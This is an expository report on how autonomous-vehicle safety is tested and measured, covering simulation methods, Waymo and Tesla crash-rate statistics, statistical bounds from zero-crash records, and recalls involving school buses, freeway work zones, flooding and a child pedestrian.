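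Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware on a motorway track and an urban track, with simulated traffic around it. The car's software received the real road and the simulated traffic as one scene. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. With a 10,000-fold speedup, a measurement that would take 100 million miles takes 10,000 miles.

That was a major advance in measuring crash rates, but the estimates still depend on the model of how people drive. Deleting uneventful moments could also cause problems if developers used the same method to train the driving policy. Ten seconds before the swerve, the scene contains a van, a neighbouring car and no visible danger. A filter that keeps only imminent collisions would discard this moment, even though it is when a defensive driver eases off.

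*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to identify critical moments more accurately than earlier work. One model removes the obviously safe moments, a second classifies the harder ones, and reinforcement learning then refines the estimated probability of an accident. Bai, Yang and colleagues designed the method for data with more than 10,000 safe examples for each dangerous one. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander and a walking robot, which don't have to predict what other drivers will do.

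### SimScale: varying the car's own position

A recording shows one path through a scene. With 3D Gaussian splatting, developers can rebuild the scene from millions of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs fitted to the camera images. They can then move the car or the vehicles around it and produce new images.

In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) used this technique to create situations that human drivers hadn't got into. They started with about 100,000 recorded scenes and shifted the car's path by up to 20 metres forwards or backwards and 2 metres sideways. Nobody had driven from those positions, so there was no human action to copy. The team tried several substitutes, including plans from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did so well on nuPlan. They trained driving networks on both real and simulated scenes and tested them on navhard, a benchmark of difficult situations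 scored out of 100.

| Planner | Real scenes only | With simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller version | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger version | 41.9 | 48.0 |

These gains came without any additional real driving. The planners may have improved partly because they had practiced on artificial images, since navhard's second stage uses scenes made with the same rendering technique. DiffusionDrive improved by 6.3 points in that stage but only 0.8 in the first, which uses real images. On a broader test of 12,146 real scenes, the four planners gained about 1 to 3 points.

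The effect of adding more simulated data depended on the model. LTF, which can produce only one plan, began to get worse once there were as many simulated scenes as real ones, probably because it was averaging several different good plans. DiffusionDrive, which can represent several possible plans, kept improving. Simulated traffic was also more useful when it reacted to the car. GTRS-Dense scored about a point higher after training on 120,000 scenes with reactive traffic than after training on 141,000 without it.

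SimScale mixes learned and rule-based driving. Two of the networks in the table improved by copying a planner made of hand-written rules. GTRS-Dense did as well or better learning from scores for possible plans than from copying the planner, but people also wrote the scoring formula.

### World Engine: practising on failures

SimScale changes the car's position, while *World Engine* also changes how the surrounding traffic behaves. It rebuilds each scene the planner was likely to fail, and a second network generates different traffic behaviour, which developers can steer towards a sudden lane change or a near-collision. The planner then drives through these variations and learns from a reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

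The researchers used 288 difficult scenes held back for testing to compare this with simpler kinds of extra training. A run succeeded if the car drove for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. Progress and the overall driving score are out of 100.

| Extra training | Success | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of ordinary scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
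| Recordings of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Driving in the rebuilt scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with generated traffic behaviour | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Finding difficult recordings and training on them didn't raise the success rate, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on fleet searches alone. The planner improved when it could act in the scene and learn from the result. Synthetic replays also produced a high success rate, but largely because the car made little progress and so had fewer chances to crash. The full method cut failures by more than half, with slightly more progress than the original planner.

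It also did better than a planner trained on twice as many real scenes. The researchers estimate that matching it with recordings alone would take 10 or 14 times as much data (the paper gives both figures), but that estimate extends a trend well beyond what they measured. The tests also ran in the same kind of simulator as the training, which may have improved its results.

Huawei's system was a harder test because its planner had already learned from 80,000 hours of driving. After training that included a million generated clips, collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 simulated cut-ins. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%, and collisions with moving objects in nearly 11,000 ordinary cases fell by 13.2%. Of these projects, Huawei's provides the best published evidence that generated events can improve a strong driving system without making its everyday driving worse.

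The road test adds very little evidence. The new version drove about 200 km around Shanghai with no interventions by a safety driver, while the old one needed one when another car cut in. Even if the new version needed an intervention every 200 km on average, it would have a 37% chance of completing the test without one.

Four-second tests also can't measure much defensive driving, such as slowing down ten seconds before a swerve. A planner trained only on the last few seconds may become excellent at emergency manoeuvres but still leave too little room. Huawei's simulated tests last about 20 seconds, which is long enough to reward caution if the danger doesn't appear too early.

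Repeating the process was less successful because several rounds of extra training tended to make the small research planner unstable. The planner may have had too little capacity to absorb the corrections. This matters for Meteor, which is designed to repeatedly find a failure, fix it and look for the next. A larger network may remain more stable, but *World Engine* does not establish whether it would.

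### World models and crashes that never happen

A reconstructed scene looks less realistic the further the car moves from its recorded path. A world model avoids this by generating the whole scene. It is a network that predicts what the sensors would register next, given what the car does.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose system from Google DeepMind. The World Model generates camera and lidar data and can simulate events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, most companies train such models only on their own driving data, whereas Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo can therefore simulate events its cars have never encountered. The simulated traffic also reacts to the car. Waymo gives no figure for how much simulation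 has improved its driving.

A world model can produce convincing images and still predict the wrong outcome. The Wisconsin researchers showed this by giving two existing models, Vista and GEM, 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. For each scene, the models received the image from half a second before impact and the car's actual path. Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In one scene, Vista made a crossing van vanish. In another, it kept the car ahead moving at the same speed as the car behind, so the gap never closed.

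The team then trained its own model on ordinary driving and accident videos, including about 6,200 crash clips. This model predicted 86% of the collisions, but it also predicted a crash in 8% of harmless dashcam clips, compared with 2% for the other two models. Its training videos came from the same collection as the test videos, though not from the same scenes, so some of its advantage may come from training on similar footage.

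These errors affect a car's decisions. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart, the researchers used each model's predicted outcomes to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had started to cross, the researchers' model chose to brake every time, while Vista did so 30% of the time. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista always correctly chose to continue, while the researchers' model chose to brake unnecessarily in 10% of cases.

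A policy trained inside a model like Vista may learn that dangerous driving has no consequences. Waymo's model may not have this fault, since a broad video collection could contain plenty of crashes. The Wisconsin experiment is still a good reason to test whether a generator can produce crashes before using it to train a car to avoid them.

### Who decides how people react?

Generated events can make up for a shortage of recordings, but the simulated people still have to behave realistically. In SimScale, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which doesn't simulate drivers distracted by their phones. World Engine's traffic network is more varied, but its developers say it doesn't capture all real interactions, especially with pedestrians and cyclists.

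Small errors in this behaviour can change what a policy learns. If every simulated van driver reacts as fast as the attentive one in the debris example, firm braking will appear safe in training, and the car will have no reason to learn to ease off earlier. Varying the debris, weather and light many times wouldn't correct this.

Generating events also requires some of the hand-written specification that end-to-end learning was meant to avoid. A person or a program has to name the scenario, decide what can vary, and define a good response. Defining a good response is the hardest step, because no human driver has shown what to do in a generated scene. World Engine uses a hand-designed reward for safety, progress and comfort, so its designers have to weigh safety against delay, as they would in self-play.

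### Naming cases that nobody has recorded

World Engine can't discover a type of failure that isn't in its recordings. Language models can get around this limit because they have learned from descriptions of many events that no test car has filmed. Mobileye's agent can describe a scenario in words for a generator to produce, and Gu and colleagues used a language model to simulate a child breaking free from a parent.

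A language model can combine familiar conditions methodically, which is a strong reason to doubt that engineers would have to think of every situation themselves. Fifty conditions, such as debris, a tailgating van or a blocked lane, produce 19,600 combinations of three, which is too many for a team to write by hand but easy for a simulator to run.

Naming a case doesn't establish how often it happens or how people behave in it. Language models were probably trained on many accounts of drivers distracted by phones, but those accounts rarely include when the driver looked up or how hard he braked. A case with no recordings is also harder to check, because Meteor's reproducibility test has to rely entirely on generated examples, and a flaw in the images might be causing the network to fail.

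Waymo, which has simulated tens of billions of miles, says simulation can't replace driving without a human in the car. It warns that simulations, like human supervisors, may "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations. Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim too, but the Wisconsin results show the same kind of smoothing in two world models.

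## Crash rates of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up from about 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In September, Waymo reported that the cars had been in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Both comparisons include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

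| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Luck can't explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers, even though three serious crashes is a small number. If Waymo's true average over this distance were nine, the chance of three or fewer would be only about 2%, and nine would still be 84% below the human figure.

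### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Crash counts are a poor measure of safety when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. Waymo therefore compares crashes per mile.

The company calculates a human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi's crash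 rate with the lower number would make the robotaxi look much worse than it is.

Many people don't report minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and raises the benchmark to match. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't corrected this way, which probably makes them slightly harder for Waymo to beat.

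Finally, Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense areas have more crashes per mile, so this adjustment can greatly raise the benchmark.

### Who has checked the method

Waymo researchers described the method in three peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) built the benchmarks, and Kusano and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. The insurer Swiss Re led a separate peer-reviewed study of liability claims, but three of the study's six authors also worked on Waymo's papers. A follow-up covering 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, so the better brakes and crash warnings in recent cars don't account for Waymo's advantage.

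The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each robotaxi crash to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

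Waymo's crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, 71% below in Los Angeles and 76% below in Phoenix, but 3% above it in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin result is based on only about 555,000 miles, which works out to two crashes.

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo expects human drivers there to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27 in their IIHS study. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably geographic, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gives extra weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS figure, although the IIHS comparison is harsh on Waymo because its rate includes injuries that were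 never reported to the police. In Phoenix, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly once the correction for unreported crashes is removed.

### What critics dispute

About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across all US operators. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When only driverless cars with people aboard were counted, the figure rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, because empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag crashes.

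Other critics object to comparing the cars with the average human driver. Streetsblog (2026) called the human standard "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues make a similar point more cautiously. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as an attentive person. Waymo agrees that a comparison with attentive, sober drivers would be useful but says nobody knows how many miles they drive.

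Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data reflect limited operating conditions. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, which suggests that Waymo drives more on slow streets. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, so it may also drive more at night, when crash rates tend to be higher. These two differences may partly cancel out.

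### Crashes between vehicles

Waymo's breakdown by crash type is more relevant to interactions than its overall rate. The table shows crashes in which somebody was hurt.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
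| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The intersection result is the best real-world evidence that an automated car can handle conflicts with other drivers. Somebody has to give way at most intersections, and people often misjudge who will. To avoid 96% of these crashes, Waymo's cars must have coped with many mistakes by others. But human drivers would have had one such crash about every 670,000 miles, which makes these conflicts common compared with having to swerve around debris while being tailgated.

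Jang's analysis supports the same conclusion without relying on mileage, because it compares the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A language model classified the crashes from their descriptions, and its labels matched the official data on crash type only 74% of the time. The result held in most, but not all, of Jang's checks for such errors.

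Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty range includes no difference.

A safety check that brakes for imaginary dangers would cause rear-end crashes. Waymo's record gives no sign that frequent or hard braking causes its cars to be rear-ended more often than human-driven cars. This doesn't show that the cars adjust their braking for the driver behind, since leaving a long gap in front would also reduce these crashes by letting the cars brake more gently.

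Secondary crashes most resemble situations with several road users, because an earlier collision has already sent vehicles in unexpected directions. Waymo had 59% fewer secondary crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. It had 19 secondary crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 30, and 9 head-on crashes that did so, where human drivers would have had 13. These airbag counts are small enough that both differences could be due to chance.

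Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second test is close to a test of defensive driving, but Waymo ran it in its own simulator, and it includes only crashes that had already happened.

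### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla's driverless fleet covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, more than two-thirds of them in Austin, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

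Tesla counts an injury only if its robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to the hospital. Waymo's method would have counted that crash, so the two companies' injury rates aren't comparable.

NHTSA's database has 43 reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Dividing 43 by 3.1 million miles would not give a valid crash rate, because the reports go back to 2025 and include cars with safety monitors. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* notes that the mileage excludes those cars. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counted 14 crashes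 by February 2026, two of them with minor injuries.

Remote driving makes Tesla's crash record harder to interpret. Most companies' remote staff only advise the software, but Tesla's can take over the driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two crashes under remote control, one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade. Neither crash was the driving policy's mistake. But remote operators may also have rescued cars from situations the software couldn't handle, and Tesla's crash count wouldn't show how often.

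### Why supervised miles don't compare

Tesla has reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for supervised driving in its customers' cars, according to Fortune (2026). This figure measures the software and the human driver together, so it is not directly comparable to robotaxi records, which look far worse.

Suppose one version of the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and an alert driver catches 99 of every 100. A better version makes one every 50,000 miles, but its driver has grown bored and catches only 95 of every 100. Both versions crash once every million miles. Without the drivers, the first would crash five times as often as the second.

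The Tesla and Waymo figures also cover different roads. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, only 42% of the supervised miles in the company's October 2026 report were off highways. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Tesla customers can also choose when to use the software and may drive difficult stretches themselves.

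Safety monitors cause the same problem in Tesla's robotaxi service. After the fleet had driven 250,000 monitored miles, Electrek calculated one crash per 62,500 miles, compared with one per 98,600 for Waymo, and noted that nobody outside Tesla knew how many crashes the monitors had prevented. Tesla's figure is also based on only four crashes, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from about one crash in 24,000 miles to one in 230,000, so it can't show that Tesla's cars crashed more often than Waymo's.

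### What zero crashes can show

If crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is

e^(−λN).

This chance is 5% when λN = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After N miles without a crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

3/N.

A fleet with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of crashing by then. The table gives this bound, per million miles, for outcomes that current fleets have not yet had.

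| Fleet and outcome | Miles | Expected from human drivers | Human rate | Upper bound for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in Los Angeles, serious injury or death | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Waymo in Atlanta, serious injury or death | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Tesla, injury after first contact by the robotaxi | 3.1 million | 9.1 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| Tesla, airbag deployment | 3.1 million | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.97 |
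| Tesla, pedestrian or cyclist struck | 3.1 million | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

Waymo's clean record in Los Angeles is informative because even the upper bound on its crash rate is less than a third of the human rate. Its record in Atlanta is equally clean but uninformative, since human drivers would have had a 15% chance of matching it.

Tesla's injury record is better evidence than its short mileage might suggest. If the company's estimate for human drivers counts crashes the same way as its total for its own cars, those cars injure people at no more than about a third of the human rate. Its count of zero for pedestrians and cyclists is very little evidence of safety, because average human drivers would have had a 59% chance of the same result. The data are also insufficient to rank Tesla against Waymo, because at Waymo's rate a fleet would have about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles,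 including those that other people caused.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse would take

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in June 2026, that would be more than 40 years.

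Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but the zero-event bound doesn't apply because its cars have been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times lists three, and Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. Judging by IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. At that rate, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

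### A rare failure behind a good average

The debris case is assumed to occur once in 200 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, a fleet would encounter it 1.4 times on average, and if its software failed in half of those encounters, it would average 0.7 crashes. The fleet would have a 51% chance of no such crash. One such crash might raise its total of injury crashes from 182 to 183, and its advantage over human drivers would still round to 82%.

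The fleet would need to drive 1.2 billion miles to have a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. Showing that a repaired version fails in fewer than one in ten of these encounters would take about 30 encounters without a failure, or 6 billion miles. A simulator could run 30 encounters in minutes, but the results would be useful only if the simulated van driver behaved realistically.

However, a failure too rare to affect the average has also hurt very few people, and the average includes every rare failure so far. If there were 1,000 situations as rare as this one, and the software failed half the time in each, those failures would have caused about 680 crashes. Waymo had 183 injury crashes of all kinds. So if failures like this usually hurt someone, its cars can't be failing that often in that many rare situations, at least on the streets where they drive.

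The same fault becomes more serious as a fleet grows, because every car runs the same software. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If one system did all of that driving, it would meet this case 16,000 times a year and crash 8,000 times.

Crash rates also miss roads where a fleet rarely drives and mistakes that injure nobody. The debris case takes place on a motorway, and Waymo's comparison excludes motorways. California stopped Waymo's freeway service after failures in construction zones that caused no collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

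### Learning, rules and the rest of the car

Waymo's record shows that its system as a whole crashes less often than human drivers do in the places it serves. Besides the learned policy and the checking layer, that system includes detailed maps, several types of sensor and remote staff who can advise the car. The human drivers it is compared with also include some who are drunk, texting or falling asleep. The record therefore doesn't show that end-to-end learning is enough on its own, or how much the hand-written limits contribute.

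In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed much more often than they did. Comparing companies can't isolate the effect of rules either, because they differ in sensors, maps, routes and speeds as well as in how they use learning. A proper test would run the same cars with and without the check. Waymo could approximate this by replaying the moments when the check rejected a plan and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it.

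Tesla's fleet will soon be a better test of whether a mostly learned system can drive safely without lidar. It would need about 18 million miles without a serious injury to show that its serious-injury rate is below Waymo's human benchmark for Austin. The fleet would reach that total around the spring of 2027 at the half a million miles a week that Tesla's public counter suggested in late October. The result would still include the effect of any help from remote drivers.

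## Recalls and investigations: repeated failures in unusual situations

Recalls and official investigations cover mistakes that crash counts leave out, such as those that led California to bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. They often describe individual events in enough detail to show what went wrong.

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to NHTSA as a recall. For driverless cars the remedy is usually a software update, and every car may already have it by the time the company files the report. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, also investigates, but it can only recommend changes.

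A failure in a situation nobody had foreseen supports the concern about rare events, but a failure in one that occurs every school day points to a different problem. How to interpret a failure also depends on whether somebody had already written a rule for the situation, whether other people's behavior affected the outcome, and whether the fix held.

### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

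Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the path.

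So the car had recognised the bus and begun to obey the law, but then a second goal outweighed the first. Elluswamy argues that hand-written rules run into this kind of conflict. But the two goals had coexisted until Waymo changed the prediction method, so the case also supports Mobileye's older warning that a software change can invalidate safety evidence from miles driven before it.

The August release may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six in Atlanta since May, and the release can't have caused any that came before it. Waymo also told NHTSA that its engineers had been looking into "increased rates" of passing stopped school buses, which implies that some cars had passed them earlier.

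Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

The Austin district listed at least five more violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23 in total, Blad (2026) reported in Education Week.

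One of the later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

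The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a suitable question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. More training might have made the driving policy confident enough not to need an answer, but the November fix did not address mistakes by the people who answer such questions. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

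Both statements can be true. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026 would have brought about 34, so luck can't explain a count of zero. But citations miss some violations. In the first event that Waymo traced to the defect, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus, and nobody cited it. NHTSA's finding is strong evidence that the update didn't end the problem, but we can't infer much from it about whether the rate rose or fell, because the period after the fix was probably longer and people were watching more closely.

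Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called an early school-bus incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). But school buses pick up children every day, and the written law on it is clear. Waymo handled a common situation badly, so the usual explanation, that the data contain too few examples, doesn't fit well.

### Freeway work zones

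Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. At the launch, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Within a year, Waymo had trouble with construction and police activity, both of which, according to Baron, engineering director Pierre Kreitmann had named among the things that can differ on freeways.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Waymo cars | What they did |
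|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic |

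A passenger in one of the May incidents, Elliot Slade, described construction signs, flashing lights and a car that sped up with police behind it. He told his fiancée they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the defect to software that prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. With the first fault, the car recognises the work zone but gives priority to another danger, much as Waymo's cars did with school buses. With the second, it doesn't recognise the zone, so neither a learned policy nor a rule about work zones would help unless the car could detect them better. Waymo didn't say how many cars had each fault.

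The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Waymo added this defensive behaviour after the event. It also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and made remote staff better able to help. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The fix did not prevent the incursion on 5 November, a little over four months later. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV linked the November incursion to "similar incidents" on 18 May, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

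Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) adds that Waymo filed two more recalls within days. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), the company noted that the work-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents".

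The failures came in groups of five, seven and three, so "isolated" describes them poorly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a layout of cones, the next probably will too. Statistically, the 16 incursions are therefore closer to four independent pieces of evidence. The grouping makes the failures worse for road workers, because the cars keep coming until somebody closes the gap or the company intervenes.

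The Interstate 280 episode is the only one of the five that clearly depended on other people's behaviour. In a traffic break, police drive back and forth across the lanes with their lights on to slow everybody behind them. The manoeuvre only works if drivers understand what it means. Potter describes footage in which an officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow. A safe-distance rule such as RSS gives a car no reason to hang back if it has room to pass, and ordinary recordings contain few traffic breaks to learn from. An engineer who thought of traffic breaks could easily write a rule for them, and Waymo had thought about police activity before the launch.

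### Flooded roads

Waymo also recalled its cars in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a lane that could be too flooded to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this could happen after the car had detected the water, so the weakness was again in how the software used the information.

Waymo had no full remedy ready. As a stopgap, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and every car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026). Keeping cars off certain roads in heavy rain is a very simple written rule that doesn't require them to recognise a flood, but it does require knowing where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported, so the stopgap was apparently not enough.

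### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica. It turned left and drove up the next street, past a queue of five cars waiting at the stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and ran between it and the tall SUV in front, into the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. This account is based on NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA had earlier said she ran from behind a double-parked SUV.

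Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked hard as soon as she began to emerge, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the initial speed of about 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

If both figures are right, the software reacted very well, but they are weaker evidence that 17 mph was a sensible speed. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking equally hard from 15 mph, starting at the same point, would have stopped before reaching her, because the square of its speed would have had to fall by only 15² = 225.

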